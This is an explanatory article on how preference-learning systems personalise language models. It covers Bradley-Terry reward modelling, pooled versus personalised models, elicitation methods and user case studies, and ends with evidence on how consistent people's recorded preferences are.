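# User case studies as evidence that a preference-learning system fits different individuals

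## What is being claimed when a system is said to fit people who want different things?

A preference-learning system infers what people want from their feedback and adapts its behaviour accordingly. The feedback may be a choice between two outputs, a rating, an edit or a written statement, and researchers call the process of obtaining it elicitation. Recommender systems have worked this way for decades, but most of the recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train the model to produce the kind of reply people chose.

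Developers often say that a preference-learning system fits people who want different things. This claim can have several meanings, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another. To distinguish them, we need to look at how a system turns choices into an estimate of preference.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a number u, its utility, and sets the probability that a person picks option a over option b at

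P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal utility, each is chosen half the time; a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The rule therefore allows the same person to choose differently when shown the same pair again. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. For language models, the utilities come from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences between scores.

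Only the differences between a user's utility scores affect the predicted probabilities of that user's choices. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 for one user's reply and 2 for another's does not show that the first user is better served. The scores become more trustworthy when they correctly predict held-out comparisons, which are choices by the user that were not used in the fitting.

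Nothing in the formula refers to who is choosing. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a model of this form estimates the average opinion of a population, as if there were one user whose preferences coincided with that average. The remedy is to let utility depend on the person h:

P(a preferred to b by person h) = σ(u_h(a) − u_h(b)).

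This requires only an anonymous tag recording who made each choice. The tag matters because people can care about the same thing but differ on whether they want more or less of it. Participants in the user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) mostly cared about the same broad dimensions of an assistant's behaviour but differed in the direction they preferred. Data from a whole population can identify such a dimension without showing which direction a given person prefers.

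### A 70/30 population

Suppose 70% of an assistant's users want brief answers, 30% want detailed ones, and everyone always picks the length they want. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the choices will predict that brief beats detailed 70% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will be brief every time, which satisfies the 70% who want brief answers and none of the 30% who want detail. Choosing the length at random, in proportion to demand, would give both groups the wrong length some of the time and satisfy fewer people on average.

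| How the system sets the length | Satisfied among the 70% who want brief answers | Satisfied among the 30% who want detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Brief at random, 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Set for each person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Barreto and colleagues make the same point with a 51/49 split and then state it generally. Let z_h be the probability that person h prefers option a, and let E be the average over people. If a system must choose without information about who is asking, its average probability of choosing the option the person prefers is at most max(E[z_h], 1 − E[z_h]). With that information, the maximum is E[max(z_h, 1 − z_h)], which is never lower. In the example, these values are 0.7 and 1.

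How large the difference is depends on whether the disagreement is between people or within each person. If everybody in a second population picked the brief answer 70% of the time, the pooled record of choices would look the same and the fitted gap would again be 0.85, but personalisation would gain nothing, because both expressions would equal 0.7. Without the tags, nobody could tell the two populations apart. An even split between users is worse still for a single model, since the fitted gap is then zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal replies and another who wants casual ones. The shared score comes out about equal for both replies and satisfies neither user. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single model with a weighted mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one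 for each subpopulation, on the ground that one reward function systematically underfits a mixed population.

Actual datasets vary a good deal in how closely they resemble the example. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how often each user's choices matched the majority vote. In a dataset whose eight "users" are reward models, agreement ranged from 33% to 93%, so for the worst-served user the majority vote was less accurate than a random guess. Among five human annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, agreement ranged only from 81% to 87%, and most of the personalised methods the researchers tried on those summaries performed about as well as the ordinary reward model. Personalisation has little to add when people mostly agree. If their preferences differ, a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's,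 as *PAFO* (2026) also argues.

Averages can mislead even when a system distinguishes between groups. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall share of 50% exactly.

### Three models and three claims

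How much can be inferred about individual fit from an average gain depends on the baseline. A generic model is used as released, with none of the study's preference data. A pooled model is trained on many people's preference data together, without regard to who gave which answer. A personalised model is further adapted with data from the person it serves, through a description in the prompt, a few extra trained parameters or a separate reward model for that person.

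Pooled models are sometimes less uniform than in the 70/30 example. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that people partly sort themselves by what they ask. If people who want detail mostly ask about medicine, a pooled model can learn to give detailed answers about medicine and will serve many of them reasonably well without any information about them as individuals.

With these baselines in place, the statement that a system fits different users splits into three claims:

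- The improvement claim: users like the system better than a baseline.
- The individual-data claim: the gain comes from each user's own data.
- The reach claim: the gain will hold for other kinds of people.

Researchers usually support the improvement claim with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's output to another's. This claim is the easiest to test, but the result depends on who judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), human raters judged personalised replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. Language models acting as judges widely rated the same kind of reply as better.

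Kirk and colleagues tested all three kinds of model on real people. They brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for PRISM, a public dataset of individual preferences. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. After the first reply, participants picked the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5% and the generic model in 22.0%, compared with 25% expected by chance. After full conversations, the personalised model scored 5.78 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model scored 4.33 points above it.

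The improvement claim therefore holds for both tuned models. The personalised model led the generic one by 5.78 points, but the pooled model, which used no information about who was talking to it, achieved roughly three-quarters of that lead. Only the remaining 1.5 points or so support the claim about individual data, and that difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the participants' rankings. If Kirk and colleagues had compared the personalised model only with the generic one, a reader would naturally have credited the whole lead to personalisation. The fourth model, a generic one with a description of the user in its prompt, won only 17.7% of first choices. Personal data can leave people less satisfied than no data, although Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this effect to the prompted models' shorter replies.

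A user's past records, placed in a prompt, may help simply because they are good examples of the task, which complicates the individual-data claim. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore substitutes matched records from other people and credits to the individual only the benefit that the substitutes fail to reproduce. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies a similar control to predicting individual evaluators' judgements. Examples from the evaluator's own past beat other people's examples for 20 of 21 evaluators on helpfulness and for 15 of 21 on harmlessness. This is decent evidence for most of these evaluators, but six showed no advantage from their own data on harmlessness. A swap test applies the same idea to users' own verdicts by having them judge blind between a model fitted to them and one fitted to somebody else.

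The reach claim can fail even where the other two succeed. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared replies written with and without a profile of the user, on 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. The judge was a reward model that received the same profile, so the results are predictions of what users would prefer. The personalised replies won 62.8% of comparisons for users whose feedback habits the paper classes as "expressive", and 38.1% for "light" responders. Over the whole sample the figure was 45.2%, because silent and light responders made up about two-thirds of it. Weighting each group equally raises it to 49.9%. A study that happened to recruit expressive and critical users would have reported a success.

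### Known users and new users

Barreto and colleagues make part of the reach claim precise by distinguishing intra-user generalisation, predicting new choices by people whose earlier choices were in the training data, from inter-user generalisation, predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including people who contributed no training data. Good results on known users do not show that a system can handle new ones. The participants in *PRISM-X* were all known users, since the personalised model had trained on their earlier ratings. For a new user, that model falls back on a generic setting learned across all contributors, so it is not yet personal in any useful sense.

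Researchers who want to measure both abilities have to divide their data twice. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) labels half of its users "seen" and half "unseen", then splits each user's choices into a part for fitting and a part for testing. Because the unseen users also supply some choices for fitting, their results measure how well a system adapts to a newcomer from a little feedback.

Barreto and colleagues report that their method can adapt to a new user with as few as 30 comparisons. It learns a set of features from many raters, then estimates only how much weight the new user gives to each. They tested it on 500 synthetic users who had been absent from training. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. The training raters and the new users also came from the same distribution. The experiment is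 therefore good evidence that the method can fit new members of the population it trained on, provided their preferences are as simple and consistent as these. It does not test the stronger claim that the method can fit a different kind of person.

Their theoretical analysis bears more directly on small studies. Let m raters give n answers each. Barreto and colleagues put a bound on the gap between a model's error in the collected data and its error over the whole population, and for large m the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

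√((W/n + B)/m).

Here W measures how much the error varies among one person's answers, and B measures how much the average error varies from person to person. Collecting more answers from each person reduces W/n but not B. A thousand answers from each of three users would measure those users' preferences precisely but barely reduce the uncertainty about everyone else. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a newly sampled person.

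### Why researchers study a few people

Given that result, the popularity of small studies needs explaining. One kind of small study is the user case study, in which a researcher studies one user or a few users closely and reports the results for each person.

This is largely because individual data are scarce. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes real preference data with individual labels as exceedingly difficult to collect and counts PRISM among the few suitable public datasets. Dong and colleagues name cost, privacy and scale as the obstacles. Existing datasets tend to have either many people with little data each or few people with a lot. After *One Adapts to Any* filters out the contributors with the least data, PRISM has 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, while the Reddit summaries have 40 annotators with about 3,750 labelled pairs each.

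Testing with real users also takes money and time, which is why *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) limits its human evaluation to two domains. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, about £5,500 in total, but the earlier record of the same people's preferences was much harder to obtain. Few researchers ask users at all. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, looked at 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found two that had run studies with real end users. Small samples are normal in neighbouring fields too. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies with a median of 20 participants.

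Close study also finds things that averages conceal, so scarcity is only part of the explanation. Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used a personalised tool for searching the scientific literature. The participants found 73% of its outputs satisfactory, but that figure does not show what was wrong with the rest. The interviews revealed nine flaws that the automated judges had missed, including profiles that overstated the user's expertise. Similarly, in the 70/30 population, one user from each side would be enough to expose the pooled model's failure, but not to show whether it fails 30% of the population or 3%.

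## How does a system learn what one person prefers?

The form of a person's feedback limits what a preference-learning system can find out about them.

### Kinds of feedback

Most systems in this literature ask people to choose between two outputs, which shows which one they prefer but not by how much, or whether either is good. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) estimates that eight comparisons take only two to three minutes, but people can dislike having to choose. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment in which users accepted decision-support software less readily when it forced them to make trade-offs between attributes.

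Some researchers also ask how strong the preference is. Peng and colleagues had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of computer-generated phone screens, marking one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other. The share of "better" answers ranged from 6% to 99.5% across participants, so "much better" from one person may mean less than "better" from someone else.

A rating applies to a single output, so ratings can show that both outputs in a pair are bad. PRISM's contributors marked each reply on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100, so that the numbers would not anchor their judgement. Ratings can require more precision than people have. In an example from Pommeranz and colleagues, people can easily say they prefer more holiday to less, but struggle to say they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28.

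Ordinal labels replace the scale with a few ordered categories. Researchers use them for exoskeletons, robotic frames that people wear to walk, because only the wearer knows how a gait feels. In an experiment from *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), three people labelled 40 gaits using four categories. The lowest, "very bad", meant that the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. A pairwise choice cannot convey this. However, to label consistently, the wearer must remember every earlier gait, while a comparison involves only the current gait and the previous one. The model therefore assumes more noise in labels than in choices.

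Users can also correct an output. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) introduced coactive learning, in which the system presents an output and the user returns a better one, though usually not the best possible. This need not be extra work for the user, since a search engine can infer corrections from clicks. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), a robot ranked three ways of moving a carton of eggs, and the user corrected the ranking by clicking on the second option, because eggs should stay upright and close to the surface below.

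*POLAR* (2022), a framework for preference learning in robotics, treats each suggestion as an implied choice of the suggested option over the one shown. It recommends assuming that suggestions are noisier than direct choices. A wearer who asks for longer steps has not yet walked with them, so the suggestion is partly a guess.

Edits are corrections to a draft. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) assumes that an expert can improve a machine's solution with less effort than it takes to solve the problem from scratch. An edit shows exactly where the user wanted a change, but not always why. Someone who shortens a paragraph and corrects a date in it has expressed a preference and fixed an error. They may have left the rest alone because it was good, or because it wasn't worth the effort to change.

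In a demonstration, the user does the whole task. This gives the system a complete example but requires the most effort, and the example reflects the user's skill as well as their taste. Many people who enjoy elegant prose cannot write it. Coactive learning suits such cases because the user only has to improve the system's output.

Written statements take little time and can cover situations that have not come up yet, but people leave out trade-offs. Twelve users in a second study by Peng and colleagues described the interfaces they liked in a median of 28 words. Some who asked for minimal screens then chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier, and some who wanted expressive designs rejected those with weak contrast. Peng and colleagues also found that the considerations people mentioned depended on the screen in front of them. For example, readable type came up more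 for a reading app. Such considerations are hard to list in advance.

Users do not always prefer the easiest method. Pommeranz and colleagues found that people liked undemanding methods, but that perceived effort did not predict how much they liked methods that let them express more. They also caution that people often form a preference while answering, so the method can influence their answers.

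### Updating an estimate

Suppose a user's taste for detail, w, is −1 (prefers brief answers), 0 (indifferent) or +1 (prefers detailed ones), each with a prior probability of 1/3. Each question offers a brief answer and a detailed one, and the user picks the detailed one with probability σ(w), which is 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value of w by the probability of the observed choice under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

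If the user picks the detailed answer three times, the multipliers are 0.27³ ≈ 0.019, 0.50³ = 0.125 and 0.73³ ≈ 0.391. Dividing each by their sum, 0.535, gives the posterior probabilities.

| Taste for detail | Before any choice | After one detailed choice | After three detailed choices | After two detailed and one brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = −1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| w = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
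| w = +1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

A user who chooses the detailed option three times out of three probably prefers detail, but there is still nearly a one in four chance that they are indifferent. Being 95% sure that they prefer detail would take eight detailed choices in a row, and a user who really has w = +1 would make all eight only about 8% of the time. If one of the first three choices goes the other way, the three together give little evidence either way.

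### Modelling one user alone

Real tastes vary along more than one dimension and take more than three values. A Gaussian process extends the same update to an entire function. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) uses one to model how a single wearer's utility f varies from gait to gait. Before any feedback, the model gives the utilities of the candidate gaits x₁, x₂, … a joint normal distribution:

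f ~ N(0, K), where K_ij = k(x_i, x_j).

The kernel function k measures how similar two gaits are, so that under the prior, similar gaits tend to have similar utilities. The model multiplies this prior by the probability of each answer given the utilities. For a pairwise choice, that probability depends on the difference between the two gaits' utilities divided by a noise parameter. Choices, labels and suggestions can each have their own noise parameter, which lets the model combine them.

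The resulting distribution is not normal and has no simple formula, so *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) approximates it with a normal distribution centered on its peak, the most probable set of utilities. This Laplace approximation gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting, including those the user has never tried.

That paper fits a separate model for each user from comparisons within the same operating context. These comparisons cannot show whether the user is happier in one context than in another, because they depend only on utility differences within a context.

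In the experiment with 40 gaits, most predicted labels fell within one category of the wearer's own label. That is a lenient standard with only four categories, since a model that always predicted "bad" would be within one category of three of them. *ROIAL* (2020), which learns from the same two kinds of answer, found that preferences over gaits differed between wearers and that the labels were very noisy. The parameters that seemed to matter most to two experienced wearers differed from those that seemed to matter most to a novice, but three people are too few to show whether experience caused the difference.

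A Gaussian process needs data only from the user whose preferences it is learning, which suits a device with a few settings. Written replies can differ in far more ways, and few users would answer enough questions to cover them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared a separate reward model for each user with a method that shares information between users. In simulations, the shared method needed about 1/25 as much data from each user to reach the same performance.

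### Borrowing from other users

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. It writes user i's reward for reply y to prompt x as a weighted sum of J shared features:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λ_i^J φ^J(x, y).

As in the method of Barreto and colleagues, everyone shares the features φ and only the weights λ_i are personal. Fitting takes four steps:

1. Collect choices by many users on the same pairs of replies, and arrange them in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
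2. Apply singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by a small number of patterns, to get a first guess at the features and weights.
3. Adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
4. For a new user, hold the features fixed and estimate only the weights, by logistic regression with a similar penalty.

Step 3 includes a penalty because the features and weights are not unique. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction, and neither does any invertible mixing of the features if the weights change to compensate. A user's weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the features the system learned. On PRISM data with 40 answers per user, going beyond six features brought diminishing returns.

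Step 1 is a serious practical obstacle because few datasets have several people judging the same pair of replies. PRISM's contributors did not judge the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues added choices made by language models simulating users. Even in their test with human volunteers, the features came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as wanting concise or verbose replies. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies in about two-thirds of comparisons.

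Peng and colleagues describe a new user as a mixture of earlier users, without a list of features. Every earlier user starts with equal weight. After each choice the new user makes, the method applies the Bayesian update above, with the earlier users in place of the three values of w, so earlier users likely to have made the same choice gain weight. To predict the new user's choice between two unfamiliar screens, the method retrieves the 100 most similar pairs on record and averages the earlier users' choices on them, giving more weight to more similar pairs and to the earlier users who most resemble the new user.

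In the first test, each of the 20 original participants took a turn as the newcomer. The method predicted 61.12% of choices correctly before the newcomer had answered anything and 62.05% after eight answers, compared with 56.46% for a pretrained model for evaluating screens. Of the final 5.6-point lead, 4.7 points came from other people's judgements and 0.9 from the newcomer's own.

In the second study, the twelve new users each wrote a description of their tastes and made eight choices. For each request, a language model generated 16 screens using the description. The mixture method picked one of them, and a language model given the description picked another. When the users compared the results blind, along with screens from two simpler methods, the mixture's picks won 60.35% of their comparisons and the language model's picks won 50.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that choices may capture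 preferences that people find hard to put into words. But part of the mixture's lead could come from preferences that most people share, because it also drew on the 20 earlier participants' judgements, and no condition tested it with equal weights, before a user had made any choices. The first test suggests that this part may be large.

Both methods score finished outputs. P-DPO, which Kirk and colleagues used for the personalised model in *PRISM-X*, changes the language model itself. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on choices without a separate reward model. DPO measures how much more probable a reply has become since training began, and uses this in place of utility:

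r(x, y, u) = β log[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, u identifies the user, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. If the user preferred reply y₁ to y₂, P-DPO minimises the average over all recorded choices of

−α log σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y₁, u₀) − r(x, y₂, u₀)).

Each term is the Bradley-Terry rule applied to the same choice. The first, user-specific term trains the model to reproduce the choice given the user who made it. The second, generic term replaces the user with a placeholder, u₀, which the model uses for new users. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. At α = 0 the model would learn nothing about individual users, and at α = 1 the placeholder would not be trained.

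P-DPO identifies each user to the model with an embedding, in this case ten learned vectors placed before the prompt as if they were words. Each embedding is a weighted combination of components that all users share, so P-DPO, like PReF, describes each person by a set of weights. Unlike PReF, it learns those weights together with the rest of the model, from choices already on record.

### Choosing the next question

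A system that can pick its own questions should ask those whose answers are uncertain and would distinguish between the remaining possibilities. Peng and colleagues choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is their measure of uncertainty.

In the example with w, the entropy starts at 1.58 bits, and the first question removes only 0.11 bits on average. If the two answers differed three times as much in detail, the user would pick the more detailed one with probability σ(3w), and the question would remove 0.48 bits on average. If the answers were equally detailed, the question would not reduce the entropy at all.

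PReF asks about the pair of replies for which the weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. It tracks how much earlier answers have revealed about each combination of features, then generates two replies that differ along the combination about which least is known. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, looks for the best reply to one question in a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images, so it doesn't need to learn the user's general tastes. At each step, it asks the user to compare the reply that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights still considered plausible. It stops once that margin is small enough. It carries no information about the user over to the next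 question.

UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as free of error and discards all weights that contradict that choice. In the example above, choosing the detailed answer once would rule out w = −1, although a user with that weight picks the detailed answer 27% of the time. The paper defends this assumption for short sessions in which people have clear and stable preferences. Its proof that the chosen reply is, with high probability, close to the best applies to a slower version that allows for inconsistent choices. The human sessions averaged about 7.5 minutes, and participants made 10 or 20 comparisons before judging the results.

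Adaptive questioning makes users harder to compare. Each of the twelve new users in Peng and colleagues' study received a different sequence of questions, so a researcher cannot compare their answers directly.

### Tastes outside the shared features

Methods with shared features need few answers from each user because they assume that everyone's tastes combine the same few features. Suppose the features are detail and formality, and a new user cares only about whether a reply gives its sources. If two replies differ only in whether they give sources, their features are identical, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the user's weights are. A thousand more answers would make the estimates of the two weights more precise but wouldn't change this prediction. If replies with sources also tend to be longer and more detailed, the system will wrongly infer that the user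 likes detail, and may then produce long replies without sources.

The features come from earlier users, so it matters who those users were. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a system that learns features and personal weights together while serving a fixed set of users, always acting on its current best estimate. Its regret is the utility users lose when its top-ranked reply is not the best one for them. Kang proves that if the users are diverse in a particular sense, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, for any learner in a broad class, worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

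The condition depends on the matrix G = E[λλᵀ], where λ is a user's vector of weights and E averages over users. Let g be the error in the system's features for some reply. Users' choices can expose the error only if gᵀGg, the average of (λ·g)², is greater than zero, which means that some users must care about what the features get wrong. Full rank in G is sufficient, because every direction in feature space then matters to at least one user. The exact condition is weaker, because it allows errors that would never change which reply is best.

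Reversing the sign of a user's weights does not change G. For example, one user might have weights (1, 0) on detail and formality, and another (−1, 0). They disagree about detail, but neither cares about formality, so a system that learned only from them could get that feature entirely wrong. A third user with weights (0, 1) would give G full rank. Two users with opposite tastes may be a poor basis for learning features, though they are a natural choice for a demonstration. Kang points out that demographic variety does not guarantee the right kind of diversity either.

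The theorem's only empirical support so far comes from simulations. In the main one, with ten users and ten features, regret levelled off in all three runs of 400,000 rounds, although one run was still producing occasional errors after round 379,000. The proof assumes that each user's best reply beats the next best by a clear margin and that the model can represent the true rewards, so it doesn't cover the user who wants sources.

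A user who cares about a feature the system lacks needs a way to add it. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that ordinary coactive learning assumes the system has access to every feature the user cares about. Its method lets users criticise a proposed option as well as improve it, so that the system can add features it lacked.

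## Are the recorded answers really that person's preferences?

If someone picks each of two replies half the time, a Bradley-Terry model gives the replies equal utility, whether the person likes both equally, has no view or always picks the reply on the left. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the same person again or ask in a different way. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should do this before they decide how to combine people's answers or personalise a model to them.

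### What an answer can mean

A stable preference is an attitude the person held before the question and would express again. A constructed preference is one the person works out while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people sometimes choose option A over option B but give B the higher rating, and they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference still reflects some of what the person cares about, but it may not hold in another context.

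People sometimes answer a question when they have no preference, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

People can also read the same question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They may then pick different replies even if they would want the same one in practice. Personalising a model would be the wrong remedy, because the difference comes from the question's ambiguous wording.

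Researchers can check for each of these:

- Repeated items: ask the same question later without pointing out the repetition. Large swings on content that gives people little to prefer suggest a non-attitude.
- Reworded items: ask for the same judgement in different words. If the answer changes, the person probably constructed it from the wording.
- Reversed order: swap the positions of the options. A person who follows the position rather than the option is not expressing a preference between the options.
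- Interviews: ask what the person took the question to mean. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass the other three checks.

Order effects can be large when the options are hard to tell apart. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect was much weaker in *PRISM-X* (Kirk and colleagues), where participants compared four chatbots and the rightmost came top in 28.6% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

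The first three checks test whether repeating a measurement gives the same result (reliability), but they do not establish that it captures what the researcher wants to measure (validity). Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found that teams often treat agreement between people as the main sign of quality, although people can agree because they all misread ambiguous instructions in the same way. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because two users who look like opposites in a case study may want different things, or one may have judged the replies on accuracy and the other on tone.

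### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median PRISM contributor was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so a more consistent minority must have supplied most of the PRISM pairs.

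In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had given different scores to exactly the same reply to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One contributor scored a chatbot's greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers called a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to prefer. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

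The percentages cover only repeats that were already inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of PRISM's answers reflect no preference. Because the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, their finding that inconsistent scores for generic replies were all non-attitudes follows largely from the definitions. PRISM's contributors also rated up to four replies at once, so some scores may have changed because the same reply appeared next to better or worse ones.

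PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning despite different wording. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but the second sounds more like ordinary engineering. With only three pairs, the interpretation of the 16.7% figure depends heavily on whether readers accept that the versions are equivalent.

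In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse than the other, and in 7.9% of ratings people scored the worse one more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues regard such reversals as non-attitudes but accept that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

In PluriHarms, raters' inconsistency was related to their opinions, so it would not simply average out over many people as pure noise would. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Dropping inconsistent people can therefore change which opinions the data represent, but the new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely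 harmful has little room to be inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Researchers could not easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency.

The main objection to this argument is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each person their own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they reply that a single noise level would still treat that person the same as someone who has no preference and someone whose answers depend on how the question is worded. A system should learn from the first person's weak preference, ignore the second person's answers and ask the third person a better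 question.

### Choice blindness

Users' explanations of their choices may not confirm that they meant them. Wu tested this on 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After each of ten choices, a new page showed a reply, presented as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. On four of those pages, it was the reply they had rejected.

Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people failed to detect 87% of swaps.

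In 21% of the swapped trials, the participant's explanation drew on the answer they had rejected. One person had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When shown a different answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to match to either answer. A user's explanation after choosing may therefore describe whatever answer is on the screen, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the choice.

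This does not show that the original choices were random. Nobody chose between the same two replies twice, and Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work. A person can choose for a good reason and then fail to recognise the chosen text on the next page, especially when the text is unfamiliar and the other reply is no longer visible. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the person's explanation matched the reply they had originally chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. That would be surprising if participants had been clicking without reading.

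The 91% may also overstate how many swaps people failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the participant objected to it in the written explanation. Nine people who had not objected to any of their four swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Some may have noticed at the time and assumed the website had made a mistake.

Explaining a choice can also change the preference behind it. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which a swap influenced people's later choices. To test whether a user's choices are stable, a researcher should therefore offer the same choices again before asking for reasons.

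### Asking again after three days

Test-retest agreement is the share of items on which a person gives the same answer when asked again later. Most preference datasets can't be used to measure it, because they rarely repeat an item. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the replies of two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, over 99.9% of the combinations of chatbot pair and prompt occurred only once.

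*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model had written one reply using personal information about the participant and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

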